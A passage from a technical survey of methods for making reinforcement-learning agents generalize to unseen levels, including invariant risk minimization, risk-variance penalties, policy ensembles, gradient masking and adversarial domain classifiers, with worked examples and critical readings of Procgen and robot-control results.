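| Doors opened, friction 1.5 | 78.2% ± 13.7 | 81.0% ± 12.6 | 2.8 points | 5 |

On grey keys, the difference in means is less than half of PPO's standard deviation and only about 1.3 times the standard error of the difference, so it could easily be chance. IPO's greater consistency is a clearer result, with a quarter of PPO's spread. On the doors, the difference is larger than either method's standard deviation only at a friction of 1.1, and only slightly. At 1.5, it is about a fifth of the spread.

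The robots' technique differed more than their scores. PPO learned to push the door with the outside of the hook on three of the five seeds, used the hook properly on one, and mixed the two on the other. IPO used the hook properly on all five. Sonar and colleagues consider proper use of the hook more robust at high friction, but it doesn't guarantee success, since IPO's results at a friction of 1.5 still varied by 12.6 points.

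The constraint does little to restrict the policy in the key task. With the encoder fixed to the identity, any policy that plays optimally with red keys and with green keys satisfies the constraint, whatever it does with grey ones. PPO's training scores match IPO's, so its policies appear to satisfy the constraint about as closely. IPO's greater consistency may come from averaging two networks or from its learning rate, which was again half of PPO's. The comparison doesn't include two averaged networks trained on pooled data, which would help separate these explanations.

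In *Invariant Policy Learning*, Saengkyongam, Thams and colleagues (2021) reach a related conclusion for contextual bandits, which are decision problems with a single step. They argue that invariance matters only if some variable that affects the reward is hidden from the agent. If the agent sees everything relevant, the best action for a given observation is the same in every environment, and ordinary training can find it. Their analysis assumes that every environment can produce every observation. This assumption fails for the grey key, which never appears in training. Hinge friction, however, is a hidden variable that affects the reward, so invariance is more likely to help in the door task.

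When the dynamics are hidden, an agent can also try to infer them and adapt. Budhraja, Gangrade and colleagues (2026), in *Data Deletion Can Help in Adaptive RL*, train a policy that takes values such as friction or gravity as input, and a second network that estimates those values from recent states and actions. An adaptive policy can use more force on a stiffer hinge, whereas an invariant policy needs one behavior that suits all values. However, training an adaptive policy requires a meaningful, low-dimensional description of what varies, which a Procgen seed does not provide.

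### From two domains to 200 levels

Sonar and colleagues cite Procgen but did not test IPO on it. The method could in principle treat each of the 200 training levels as a domain, but this would take a lot of computation.

It would need 200 actors and 200 critics. With the identity as the encoder, each would be a full image-processing network, and the agent would have to run all 200 actors to choose a single action. A variable encoder would reduce the computation by letting the players share the image processing and keep only small output layers of their own.

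Data would be even scarcer, because each level gets only about 82 steps in a standard PPO batch, which is very few for training a separate actor and critic. Giving every player a full batch on each turn would take about 3.3 million steps per pass. The usual budget of 25 million steps would then allow each player fewer than eight rounds of updates, compared with about 1,500 for ordinary PPO. Each player would also have little influence, because a change in its scores changes the average by only 1/200 as much.

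Even with unlimited computing power, the players could reach an equilibrium where the average policy has memorized every training level, since this satisfies the IRM constraint. Dividing the levels into a few random groups would reduce the computation, but the groups would lack the systematic differences that IRM learns from.

### Criticisms of invariant risk minimization

Theoretical work on classifiers has found similar weaknesses in IRM. Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, assume that each example has some invariant features, which relate to the label in the same way in every environment, and *m* environmental features, whose relation to the label varies. They also assume unlimited data from each environment. In the linear case, IRM finds the right predictor if there are more than *m* training environments. With *m* or fewer, it generally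 selects a predictor that uses environmental features.

The reason is again a matter of counting equations. Let μ_e be the average of the environmental features for positive examples in environment *e*, with the opposite average for negative examples, and let σ_e² be their variance. IRM can look for a direction *p* with

$$p^{\top}\mu_e=c\,\sigma_e^{2}\quad\text{for every training environment } e$$

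where *c* is a constant. This gives one equation per environment and *m* unknowns, so a solution usually exists when the environments are few. The best weight on the combined feature is then the same in all of them. The feature passes the test and lowers the training error, but a new environment need not satisfy the equation.

Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a nonlinear encoder that outputs only invariant features near the training data and all features elsewhere. Its penalty is close to zero. In environments far enough from the training ones, it behaves like an encoder from ordinary training, and if the environmental features there indicate the wrong label, its predictions are almost always wrong.

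Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021), in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, show that the practical version of IRM can do worse than ordinary training. In their example, the label is +1 or −1 and the inputs are two noisy copies of it. The first copy is wrong 10% of the time in every environment. The second is wrong 20% of the time in one training environment, 25% in the other and 90% in the test environment. The ideal predictor uses only the first copy and has a test loss of 0.18, compared with 0.28 for ordinary training and 0.38 for IRM restricted to linear predictors.

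The restricted version checks only whether multiplying all the predictions by a constant would reduce the error. Two undesirable predictors that use both copies also pass this check, and one of them has a lower training loss than the ideal predictor. Adding more training environments of the same kind would not change which predictor is chosen.

Small samples cause further trouble. Kamath and colleagues give another example, which has three environments. Shifting the error rates by at most half a percentage point, as sampling noise might, left the restricted version with a predictor that always outputs zero. A moderate penalty tolerates such noise better than a strict constraint. With only 82 correlated frames per level, the noise in Procgen would be far larger than half a point.

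Some of these criticisms have answers. IPO uses the game instead of the gradient penalty, and *Towards Understanding Variants of Invariant Risk Minimization through the Lens of Calibration* (2024) notes that giving each environment its own predictor removes the restriction to linear predictors. The failure with the two noisy copies therefore does not apply directly to IPO, though the game has its own convergence problems.

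Kamath and colleagues also prove that if the possible inputs and labels are finite in number and the environments vary smoothly enough with some parameter, almost any two environments are enough to identify the predictors that are invariant across all of them. A controlled factor could satisfy the smoothness condition, but levels don't vary smoothly from one seed to the next.

The nonlinear construction proves that a bad solution exists, but not that training will find it. Kamath and colleagues add that the construction relies on environments that barely overlap, which lets the encoder memorize them. This limitation does little to rule out the problem in Procgen, where images from different levels rarely coincide.

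Sequential decisions pose a difficulty that classification does not, because each action affects what the agent sees next. In *Invariant Causal Imitation Learning for Generalizable Policies*, Bica, Jarrett and van der Schaar (2023) added the IRM penalty to existing methods for imitating an expert from recorded play and concluded that this was generally "not good enough". Their own method also learns how the invariant features change over time and keeps the agent close to situations the expert visited.

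### Penalizing differences in risk

A simpler approach is to compare how well one policy does in each domain, without asking whether another policy could do better. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* (2020) introduced this idea as REx. Its most practical version adds the variance of the domains' losses to their sum:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \sum_{d}L_d(\theta)+\beta\,\mathrm{Var}\big(L_1(\theta),\dots,L_n(\theta)\big)$$

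L_d is the loss in domain *d*, and β sets the strength of the penalty. A model that relies on color will usually do better in domains where color is more reliable, so equal losses suggest that it has stopped relying on color. The method needs only one network and one number per domain, so it takes much less computation than a game with 200 players.

REx is also designed for a case that IRM does not address, in which the domains differ only in how common each input is and the right answer for each input stays the same. The raw input then already satisfies the IRM constraint, so IRM is not expected to improve on ordinary training. REx can still help by giving more weight to the domains with the highest losses. It outperformed IRM on simulated robot tasks in which the experimenters added noisy copies of the true state to the observations.

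REx penalizes differences in loss between domains, whether the model has learned too little in one domain or that domain is simply harder. This is a weakness in games, because levels differ in difficulty. Suppose the best possible policy earns 10 points in one level and 6 in another. If the loss is minus the return and β is 1, the objective, which REx minimizes, is −16 + 4 = −12. If the policy instead earns 2 fewer points in the easier level, the objective falls to −14 + 1 = −13, so the penalty rewards playing badly in easy levels.

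REx also lacks strong theoretical support. In *Risk Variance Penalization*, Xie, Ye and colleagues (2020) try to provide some by replacing the variance in the penalty with its square root. Rosenfeld and colleagues show that their own negative results extend to both versions.

Domain invariant Q-learning (DIQL) avoids the problem of unequal difficulty by comparing two pictures of the same moment. Dupuis, Rabarisoa and colleagues (2022), in *Domain invariant Q-learning for model-free robust continuous control under visual distractions*, apply the variance penalty to value-based learning, in which a network Q predicts the return that will follow each action. Its error is the difference between its prediction and a target made up of the reward received and its prediction for the next step:

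$$L(o,o')=\Big(Q(o,a)-r-\gamma\max_{a'}\bar Q(o',a')\Big)^{2}$$

Here *o* and *o*′ are the current and next images, and Q̄ is a slowly updated copy of the network. The simulator draws every scene twice, once clean and once with changed colors, a video in the background and a moving camera. Pairing each version of the current image with each version of the next gives four errors. DIQL minimizes their sum plus β times their variance. All four involve the same state, action and reward, so they should differ only because of the images' appearance.

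Dupuis and colleagues tested DIQL on six robot control tasks with four seeds each, using background videos that the agents had not seen in training. Averaging the losses over both pictures did no better than standard training on the distracting picture alone, and DIQL clearly outperformed both. DIQL adds the mixed pairs and the variance penalty to the averaging method, so this comparison does not show how much of the improvement comes from the penalty.

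The tasks did not include Procgen, and a researcher would first have to modify its games to draw the same state in two styles.

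## Splitting the levels: policy ensembles and gradient agreement

Two other methods from 2020, unlike IPO and DIQL, work on unmodified levels and need only the seed as a label. Bertran and colleagues trained ten policies, each on a separate set of CoinRun levels, and used their average to play the game. Parascandolo and colleagues treated every level as its own environment and changed a network weight only when the gradients from enough levels would move it in the same direction.

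### How a finite set of levels becomes recognizable

In a game that generates new levels forever, the next state depends on the current state, the action and chance. Bertran and colleagues prove that this stops being true once the agent replays a finite set of levels. Each level always responds in the same way to the same actions, so the only thing left to chance is which level the agent is in. Everything it has seen and done so far, its history *H*, is evidence about that. For a set *I* of training levels, the chance of a given next state *s*′ and reward *r* is

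$$T^{I}(s',r\mid H,a)=\sum_{i\in I}P(i\mid H,I)\;\mathbf{1}\big[\text{level } i \text{ produces } (s',r) \text{ after } H \text{ and } a\big]$$

Suppose an enemy waits beyond the edge of the screen in 30% of all levels, so a running jump on a new level carries a 30% risk. If the agent's history fits only one of its 500 training levels, the risk is either 0% or 100%, and the agent can learn which. The background helps the agent narrow down which level it is in, and so do events. For example, only one training level might have two enemies before the first platform.

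Removing the agent's memory would make levels harder to recognize, but the agent may need it to keep track of things that have left the screen.

Bertran and colleagues also bound the generalization gap. If a policy's value always lies between −*C*/2 and *C*/2, then

$$\Big|\,\mathbb{E}\big[V^{I}_{\pi}-V_{\pi}\big]\Big|\ \le\ \sqrt{\frac{2C^{2}}{|I|}\;\mathrm{MI}(I;\pi)}$$

Here V^I is the policy's value on the training levels, V is its value on the whole game, and MI is the mutual information between the set of training levels and the trained policy. MI concerns which levels were in the training set, not whether the features reveal the current level. The paper prints the absolute value inside the expectation, but that version cannot hold. A policy fixed in advance has zero mutual information with the training levels, yet its average score on 500 of them still differs slightly from its true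 average.

The bound gives a reason to make policies depend less on their training levels, but it is too loose to predict a gap. The coin in CoinRun is worth 10 points, so *C* is 20, and with 500 levels the right-hand side is √(1.6 MI). The bound therefore allows the unregularized agent's gap of 2.27 points once MI reaches about 3.2 nats (less than 5 bits), and a neural network can store far more information than that.

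### Ten policies and a consensus

In their method, the instance-agnostic policy ensemble (IAPE), all ten policies share an encoder, which consists of convolutional layers and a recurrent layer that carries information from one time step to the next. On top of it, each subset *m* of about 50 levels has its own small policy head π_m and its own value head. The consensus policy averages the action probabilities:

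$$\bar\pi(a\mid b)=\frac{1}{10}\sum_{m=1}^{10}\pi_m(a\mid b)$$

where *b* is the output of the shared encoder. The consensus plays every training level, and it also plays the test levels. When it finishes an episode on a level from subset 3, the resulting data update the third policy head, the third value head and the shared encoder, but none of the other heads.

The third head therefore learns from actions that it did not choose. The algorithm corrects for this by weighting rewards by the head's probability of taking the same actions divided by the consensus's probability, and it limits this weight to between ½ and 2. If the head gives an action a probability of 0.6 and the consensus gives it 0.4, the weight is 1.5. Three such steps in a row would give a weight of 1.5³, or about 3.4, which the algorithm cuts to 2.

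Letting the consensus play is meant to prevent tricks that work on only a few levels. Suppose one of ten heads has learned that a certain landing spot is always clear, so it always takes a running jump, and the other nine never do. The consensus averages their probabilities, so it jumps only 10% of the time. In IPO, which averages scores instead, a single player could override the rest. The trick becomes common only if several other heads, trained on different levels, also learn it.

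The shared encoder is less protected against specializing to individual levels. Bertran and colleagues expect specialization to happen in the heads, and they add an L2 penalty to discourage large weights. However, recognizing levels helps the value heads, so training still favors an encoder that identifies the level.

### Results on 500 CoinRun levels

The agents trained for 256 million frames. The first baseline used batch normalization, which rescales the signals inside the network. The second added an L2 penalty, and the third also added Cutout, which covers random rectangles of the image. IAPE used batch normalization and the L2 penalty but not Cutout. An agent trained on unlimited levels served as the upper bound.

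| Method | Training levels | Unseen levels | Gap | Difference from the unlimited agent's actions, unseen levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Batch normalization | 9.74 ± 0.09 | 7.47 ± 0.25 | 2.27 | 0.57 |
| + L2 | 9.56 ± 0.14 | 7.49 ± 0.22 | 2.07 | 0.19 |
| + L2 and Cutout | 9.36 ± 0.15 | 7.99 ± 0.20 | 1.37 | 0.15 |
| IAPE | 9.54 ± 0.13 | 8.23 ± 0.18 | 1.31 | 0.10 |
| Unlimited levels | 9.14 ± 0.14 | 9.05 ± 0.23 | 0.09 | – |

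In the game Cobbe and colleagues designed, only the coin gives a reward and reaching it ends the level, so a score of 8.23 means the agent solved about 82% of the levels. IAPE closed almost half the gap between the plain baseline and the ceiling. Cutout with L2 closed a third of it, using one policy and a simple change to the images. The two methods differ by 2.4 percentage points, which is about the size of the uncertainty in each score.

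The last column compares how often two agents used each action over a whole level, using KL divergence, which is zero when the frequencies match. Similar frequencies evidently don't mean that an agent plays well, since adding L2 to the baseline cut the divergence by two thirds but left the score on unseen levels almost unchanged. The column is therefore weaker support for IAPE than it appears.

Episode lengths give some evidence that the plain baseline memorized shortcuts. On training levels that the agents completed, the unlimited agent took an average of 4.65 more steps than the baseline, IAPE 2.73 more and Cutout 3.3 more, in a game where episodes last 45 to 50 steps. On unseen levels, the unlimited agent took only 1.51 more steps than the baseline. This pattern would be expected if the baseline moved faster through levels it had memorized, but the differences varied a lot from level to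 level, with standard deviations of 8 steps or more.

### Is it the splitting or the averaging?

Bertran and colleagues also trained an ensemble in which each policy played its own subset of levels, instead of the ensemble playing by consensus as in IAPE. It did worse than IAPE on unseen levels, and its policies agreed less with one another. In IAPE, the weights of the ten policy heads were nearly parallel, with a cosine similarity of about 0.92. Playing by consensus seems to have made the policies more similar.

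The IAPE experiments did not include ten heads that all train on all 500 levels, which would show whether the split itself is useful. Averaging can help even without a split. In *How Ensembles of Distilled Policies Improve Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning*, Weltevrede, Spaan and colleagues (2025) trained networks to copy one policy for a simulated robot arm, using the same four arm positions for every copy. On new positions, a single copy scored 0.78, an average of ten scored 0.86 and an average of 100 scored 0.98. These were separate networks rather than heads on one encoder, so the gain might be smaller in IAPE, but some of IAPE's advantage over a single policy probably comes from averaging alone.

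A later method, LEEP, addresses the same problem with overlapping samples of levels. Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues (2021), in *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult*, gave four policies their own random samples of the 200 Procgen training levels, drawn with replacement. If each sample has 200 draws, it contains about 126 different levels. Each policy *i* plays its own levels and minimizes

$$L_i=L_{\text{PPO}}(\pi_i)+\alpha\,\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_i\,\Vert\,\pi_{\max}\big)\big],\qquad \pi_{\max}(a\mid s)\propto\max_j\pi_j(a\mid s)$$

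The second term penalizes disagreement with a combined policy, which takes the highest probability that any of the four policies gives to each action and rescales the results to sum to 1. If three policies choose left with probability 0.9 and the fourth chooses right with probability 0.9, averaging gives left a probability of 0.7, while the maximum rule gives each direction a probability of 0.5.

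Over five seeds, LEEP clearly beat PPO on unseen levels of Maze, Heist and Dodgeball, and matched it on BigFish. On Maze with only 50 training levels, PPO's test score fell below the untrained policy's during training, and LEEP avoided this. An ensemble without the penalty also beat PPO, but by less. Replacing the maximum with an average gave worse results.

Ghosh and colleagues explain the gains without appealing to invariant features. In one example, an agent guesses what a picture shows and loses a point for every wrong guess until it is right. A standard agent learns to be certain, because certainty is optimal on the training pictures, so it may repeat the same wrong guess forever on a new picture. An agent that guesses at random after its first mistake has the same training score and does better on new pictures. A combination of policies behaves somewhat like this, because it varies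 its actions wherever its members disagree. In a maze, that could free an agent that would otherwise keep walking into a wall, even if its features identify every training level.

Splitting levels can also raise test scores by improving training. Jia, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Policy Optimization with Generalist-Specialist Learning*, trained one PPO agent on 1,024 levels until it stopped improving. They then made 75 copies, trained each on about four of the hardest levels, and used recordings of the copies' play to give the original agent extra rewards. On BigFish, the score on unseen levels rose from 24.3 to 30.0, but the generalization gap also grew, from 0.3 to 1.1. When the original agent only imitated the copies, it scored 25.3 on training levels and 22.1 on unseen ones, worse than plain PPO. Imitating policies that have each mastered a few levels can evidently hurt performance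 on new levels, the danger that IAPE's consensus is supposed to reduce.

### The AND-mask

Parascandolo and colleagues work with gradients instead of policies. Ordinary training averages the gradients from all examples, so a large gradient from one level can change a weight even if every other level would be worse off. They compare this to a logical OR, since a pattern needs to be useful only somewhere. Their AND-mask requires agreement. With *d* levels, and g_{e,j} for the gradient of level *e* with respect to weight *j*, the rule is

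$$m_j=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } \big|\sum_{e}\mathrm{sign}(g_{e,j})\big|\ge\tau d\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}\qquad\quad \theta_j\leftarrow\theta_j-\eta\,m_j\,\frac{1}{d}\sum_{e}g_{e,j}$$

The threshold τ runs from 0, which gives ordinary training, to 1, which requires every level to agree. Here is an example with four levels and two weights:

| | Level A | Level B | Level C | Level D | Average | Sum of signs |
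|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight 1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.20 | 4 |
| Weight 2 | 2.0 | −0.2 | −0.3 | −0.1 | 0.35 | −2 |

With a learning rate η of 0.1, ordinary training lowers weight 1 by 0.02 and weight 2 by 0.035. The larger change, to weight 2, helps only level A. With τ = 1, a weight can change only if its sum is 4 or −4, so the mask lets weight 1 change and freezes weight 2.

A lower threshold can let a weight move against the majority of levels. With τ = 0.5, a sum of −2 is enough, so weight 2 changes too. The mask only checks whether most levels agree, and the average still sets the size and direction of the change. Here the average is positive, so the weight moves in the direction that suits level A and against the other three.

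A strict mask is very good at removing noise. If the signs were coin flips, four levels would all agree one time in eight, and 64 levels almost never. But the mask also removes useful signals. Suppose a weight should decrease in every level, and each level's estimated gradient has the correct sign 95% of the time. All 64 signs would then be correct in only about 4% of updates.

### Imitating an expert on 64 levels

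The CoinRun test used imitation because imitation is simpler than reinforcement learning. Parascandolo and colleagues trained an expert with PPO for 400 million steps, trained a second network to copy it, and tested that network on 2,000 states, each from a different unseen level.

Standard software adds up the gradients in a batch before anyone can inspect their signs, so they used a different version of the mask. Each batch came from one level, and the algorithm kept a running average of each weight's gradient signs:

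$$a_j\leftarrow\beta_3\,a_j+(1-\beta_3)\,\mathrm{sign}(g_j),\qquad m_j=1\ \text{ if }\ |a_j|\ge\tau$$

They ran 1,024 trials each for the mask and the standard optimizer, Adam, with different settings. The ten best masked runs matched the expert more closely on unseen levels than the ten best runs without the mask. The five best had a KL divergence from the expert of between 0.0165 and 0.0167. The comparison used each run's lowest test loss, so the stopping point depended partly on the test levels. It also measured only similarity to the expert, not how many more coins the student would collect.

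The best settings required much less agreement than a logical AND. In the best run, β₃ was 0.79 and τ was 0.36. With these values, the running average depends mostly on the last five or so batches, and a weight can change if about 68% of the signs agree, counting recent ones more. By a normal approximation, roughly 30% of weights with random signs would pass at any moment. The search could have chosen a stricter rule, but the best five runs all used thresholds between 0.36 and 0.47. The result therefore supports mildly filtering gradients that conflict between successive levels, but it provides little evidence about requiring all 64 to agree.

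### Frozen weights and noisy signs

In *SAND-mask*, Shahtalebi, Gagnon-Audet and colleagues (2021) examined why the strict version is fragile. With four environments, the gradients' signs can combine in 16 ways, and 14 of them freeze the weight. They call the regions where this happens dead zones. Training can still cross a dead zone if the optimizer has momentum, because the weight keeps moving in the direction of earlier gradients. When they removed momentum, the mask failed on the synthetic problem that Parascandolo and colleagues had designed to demonstrate it. The mask was also sensitive to noise in the data and to the network's starting weights, since a tiny gradient with the wrong sign counts as much as a large one.

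In that problem, a spiral pattern determines the label in every environment, while much simpler cues also predict it but change from one environment to the next. With 16 environments, the mask reached 88.0% accuracy on new ones, compared with 45.8% for ordinary training. This repeats the original success, but the size of the advantage depended heavily on how the settings were chosen. When Shahtalebi and colleagues chose them using data from the test environments, ordinary training reached 94.2% and the mask 97.3%.

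On DomainBed, a collection of seven image classification datasets, the mask averaged 65.5% accuracy, compared with 66.6% for ordinary training. The same paper's replacement for the mask, which allows partial updates and also considers whether the gradients are similar in size, averaged 64.6%.

The signs would be even noisier in reinforcement learning, because PPO has only about ten frames per level in each gradient step and has to estimate from later rewards whether each action was good. Even if all 200 training levels should change a weight in the same direction and each level's sign were correct 99% of the time, they would all agree on only about 13% of updates to that weight. Pooling levels into larger groups would make the signs more reliable, but the mask would no longer detect a shortcut that works for most of a group.

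## Adversarial classifiers of level or domain

A gradient mask compares how levels would change each weight, which is hard to estimate from a few frames. Adversarial methods compare the features instead. They train the encoder to produce features from which a domain classifier cannot predict the domain or level. If the features from levels with red keys and levels with green keys become indistinguishable, a policy that receives only the features cannot use the key color.

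### Gradient reversal

Ganin and Lempitsky introduced the technique for image classifiers in 2014, in a design now called the domain-adversarial neural network (DANN). With DARL, Li and colleagues brought it to reinforcement learning. Each batch of images goes through these steps:

1. The encoder turns an image *s* into a feature vector *z*, which has 50 numbers in DARL.
2. The domain classifier reads *z* and gives a probability P_D for each domain.
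3. The classification loss is L_D = −ln P_D(*y* | *z*), where *y* is the correct domain. It is near zero for a confident correct answer and large for a confident wrong one.
4. Backpropagation computes how each weight affects the loss, and the classifier's weights move in the direction that lowers it.
5. On its way back to the encoder, the gradient passes through a gradient reversal layer, which multiplies it by −λ. The encoder's weights therefore move in the direction that raises the loss.

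The reversal layer has no weights and leaves the features unchanged. Li and colleagues define it with two equations, G(z) = z and dG/dz = −λI. No function satisfies both, but software can apply the first when computing features and the second when computing gradients.

Suppose the features are a single number *z*, there are two domains, and the classifier gives the first domain a probability of σ(*wz*), where the sigmoid σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. For an image from the first domain with *w* = 2 and *z* = 0.5, the probability is 73%. With a learning rate of 0.1, the classifier's step raises *w* to about 2.013, which increases the probability slightly. Without reversal, the encoder's step would raise *z* to 0.554 and increase the probability further. With λ = 1, it lowers *z* to 0.446, and the probability falls to 71%.

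The encoder also has to remain useful for the task, so DARL minimizes a combined loss:

$$L=L_Q+\beta L_D,\qquad \text{encoder gradient}=\frac{\partial L_Q}{\partial\theta_E}-\beta\lambda\,\frac{\partial L_D}{\partial\theta_E}$$

θ_E denotes the encoder's parameters and β the weight of the classification loss. L_Q is the critic's squared error in soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard algorithm for continuous actions. Without L_Q, the encoder could defeat the classifier by giving every image the same features. The policy also uses the features, but its loss does not update the encoder.

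The reversal strength λ grows during training:

$$\lambda_p=\frac{2}{1+e^{-10p}}-1$$

where *p* rises evenly from 0 to 1 over the first million steps. This gives a λ of about 0.46 a tenth of the way through the ramp and 0.99 halfway. The classifier's first predictions are close to random, and a weak reversal limits how much their noise disturbs the encoder.

### What the classifier's loss reveals

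A classifier that has learned nothing gives each of *n* equally common domains a probability of 1/*n*, so its loss is ln *n*. This is 1.39 nats for DARL's four backgrounds and about 5.3 nats for 200 Procgen levels, where its accuracy is 0.5%. Adversarial training has succeeded if the loss stays near this value however long the classifier trains, and the agent still plays well. In Procgen, the target loss is slightly lower than ln *n* because levels with longer episodes supply more frames. If half the levels supplied twice as many frames as the other half, a classifier could reach 5.24 nats without using the features, by giving each level a probability equal to its share of the frames.

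Chance accuracy does not prove that the features are invariant. On fresh frames from equally common levels, the average loss obeys

$$\mathbb{E}[L_D]\ \ge\ \ln n-I(Z;L)$$

where I(Z;L) is the level information, the mutual information between the features and the level. A loss of 1 nat on 200 levels shows that the features carry at least 4.3 nats of level information. A loss of 5.3 nats is compatible with any amount, because the classifier may be too small, may have trained too briefly or may have failed altogether.

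*Adversarial Error Correction for Visual Autoregressive Generation* (2026) reports a failure of this kind in a network trained to distinguish real images from generated ones by their features. The network labeled every sample as real. With equal numbers of each, its accuracy would be 50%, the same as if the features matched. A version that was given decoded images instead of features trained normally, so there were probably differences to find.

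A classifier loss above ln *n* does not mean that the features hide the domain better. The encoder can raise the loss by swapping the features of two domains, so that images with red keys get the features that the classifier associates with green. The classifier then assigns high probability to the wrong domain, but the features still reveal the color, and a few more updates would correct the classifier.

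A better test is to freeze the encoder after training and fit a new, larger classifier to its features. The ideal accuracy may still be well above chance, because a policy sometimes needs features that also identify the level. In Maze, for example, the agent cannot ignore the layout, and *How the level sampling process impacts zero-shot generalisation in deep reinforcement learning* (2023) found that a classifier identified the correct level more than 80% of the time.

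### DARL on simulated robots

Li and colleagues tested DARL on four simulated robot tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite. They trained the agents on four still backgrounds and tested them on two new ones, with three random seeds per task. The main baselines were SAC with randomly cropped images, which DARL builds on, and DrQ, which averages the value function over several altered copies of an image. DARL scored higher than both on the new backgrounds in all four tasks, and in some tasks it also scored higher on the training backgrounds.

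The researchers then tested the same agents on six moving backgrounds, mostly natural videos. In the cheetah-running task, SAC lost 74.1% of its performance on the background whose features were furthest from those in training. DARL lost 23.5% on its own furthest background.

These tests don't use generated levels, and the label marks exactly what the encoder should discard. They show that an adversary can remove a known distraction when it has only a few values and there is plenty of data for each, but they don't cover the case of 200 labels that each correspond to a different layout.

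Li and colleagues also tried training the encoder to make the classifier give all the domains equal probabilities. Under gradient reversal, the encoder's gradient is proportional to 1 − P, where P is the probability the classifier gives the correct domain, so it can nearly vanish if the classifier learns quickly. The factor 1 − P falls from 0.27 at P = 73% to 0.001 at P = 99.9%. With two domains, the gradient of the equal-probability objective is proportional to P − ½, so it stays large when the classifier is confident.

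Despite this advantage, the alternative had slightly lower test scores and slightly more variation than gradient reversal. It also trained more slowly because it updates the classifier and the encoder in separate passes. One training episode took 20.4 seconds with plain SAC, 23.4 with gradient reversal and 30.3 with the alternative.

### Wasserstein distance between two styles

WAPPO replaces the classifier with a network that measures the Wasserstein-1 distance between two sets of features, which is the least work needed to move one distribution onto the other. Suppose every image in one style has the feature value 0 and every image in another has the value *d*. The Wasserstein-1 distance is then *d*, so it falls steadily as the encoder brings the features closer. A good classifier separates the two styles perfectly whether *d* is 5 or 0.1, so its loss barely changes.

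Roy and Konidaris estimate this distance with a scoring network *f*, which gives each feature vector a number:

$$W(P_s,P_t)=\max_{f}\Big(\mathbb{E}_{x\sim P_s}\big[f(h(x))\big]-\mathbb{E}_{x\sim P_t}\big[f(h(x))\big]\Big)$$

Here *h* is the encoder, P_s and P_t are the distributions of images in the source and target styles, and the slope of *f* may not exceed 1. The scoring network learns to maximize the difference in average score. The encoder learns to minimize both this difference and the PPO loss. In the paper's pseudocode, the encoder's step has the opposite sign and would push the styles apart, but the text makes clear that the encoder is meant to bring them together.

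The estimate is only accurate if the scoring network keeps up with changes in the encoder, so WAPPO updates the network five times for each update of the agent. The network has eight layers of 512 units, or nearly 2 million weights, compared with about 5,500 in DARL's classifier. WAPPO clips each of the network's weights to a fixed range to limit the slope of *f*.

The target images come from a buffer available during training, so the encoder has already seen the test style. Roy and Konidaris used one source style and one target style per trial. They ran five trials for each easy game in their modified Procgen and three for each hard game. As baselines, they used plain PPO, PPO with a penalty on the distance between the two styles' features, and VR Goggles, which translates target images into the source style, and compared WAPPO with each.

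| Modified Procgen games | WAPPO best in the target style | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14 of 16 | CoinRun and Chaser, where WAPPO matched the best baseline |
| Hard | 12 of 16 | Plunder, Chaser and Leaper, where it matched PPO; Maze, where it did worse than PPO |

Roy and Konidaris attribute the Maze result to the small differences between styles there and to the game mainly testing path planning. The penalty then has little to remove, but it can still be harmful. For instance, if the images in the buffer come from less skilled play than the agent's own, they show the mouse in different parts of the maze. Matching the two sets of features would blur information about the mouse's position.

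WAPPO also performed worse than VR Goggles on a simpler task, balancing a pole on a cart, where the cart and pole fill most of the image. In Procgen, the player's character is small, and Roy and Konidaris argue that translation networks give little priority to objects that occupy few pixels.

### Classifying generated levels

Neither DARL's original tests nor WAPPO's used unmodified Procgen levels. Lee, Ahn and Park (2022), in *Style-Agnostic Reinforcement Learning*, reran DARL on eight Procgen games with 200 training levels and 100 million steps, four times the usual budget. These are the scores on unseen levels, with the mean and standard deviation of three runs:

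| Game | PPO | DARL |
|---|---|---|
| StarPilot | 30.37 ± 11.14 | 21.97 ± 10.66 |
| Climber | 6.73 ± 1.27 | 7.03 ± 1.37 |
| Jumper | 6.00 ± 2.65 | 7.67 ± 1.53 |
| Ninja | 6.00 ± 2.83 | 7.33 ± 0.58 |
| CoinRun | 8.67 ± 1.15 | 9.33 ± 1.15 |
| Maze | 4.67 ± 0.58 | 3.67 ± 1.15 |
| BigFish | 10.37 ± 3.27 | 9.07 ± 4.05 |
| Dodgeball | 4.13 ± 1.75 | 4.47 ± 2.73 |

DARL did better than PPO in five games and worse in three. Its average rank among the eight methods tested was 4.5, compared with 4.9 for PPO. In every game, their scores differed by less than the larger of their two standard deviations.

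The test was probably very noisy. In Jumper, Ninja, CoinRun and Maze, a level gives either 10 points or 0, and every reported score is a multiple of 1/3. Three runs of ten test episodes each would produce this pattern. If the scores were produced that way, a score near 5 would have a standard error of about 0.9 points from the choice of test levels alone.

Lee and colleagues say that DARL used "style labels", but the only label available in unmodified Procgen is the level seed. Their DARL network has about 52,000 more parameters than their PPO network. A single layer from 256 features to 200 labels would need 51,400, so each level was probably its own label. A one-layer classifier would also be weak, and an encoder could defeat it without removing much information about the level.

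*Adversarial Discriminative Feature Separation for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2022) introduces ADFS, a method designed specifically for generated levels. Its discriminator takes the features of two observations and predicts whether they come from the same level, while the policy's encoder learns features that make this prediction fail. ADFS also splits the representation into level-invariant and level-discriminative features, and uses the level-discriminative ones to correct the direction in which the discriminator learns.

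The ADFS abstract describes training the discriminative features by reducing their similarity within a level and increasing it between levels. This is probably a slip, because features that identify a level should be similar within it and different between levels. The abstract gives no Procgen scores but describes the results as "quite competitive" with the best methods of the time, which suggests that ADFS roughly matched them.

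A discriminator that predicts whether two frames come from the same level needs only one output, rather than one for each of 200 levels, and what it learns from one level can help with another. But only about one random pair in 200 comes from the same level, so training has to sample such pairs deliberately. Frames from the same episode also tend to show similar situations, such as the same enemy at nearly the same distance. The discriminator could use this similarity to identify same-level pairs, and an encoder that fooled it would then lose information the policy needs.

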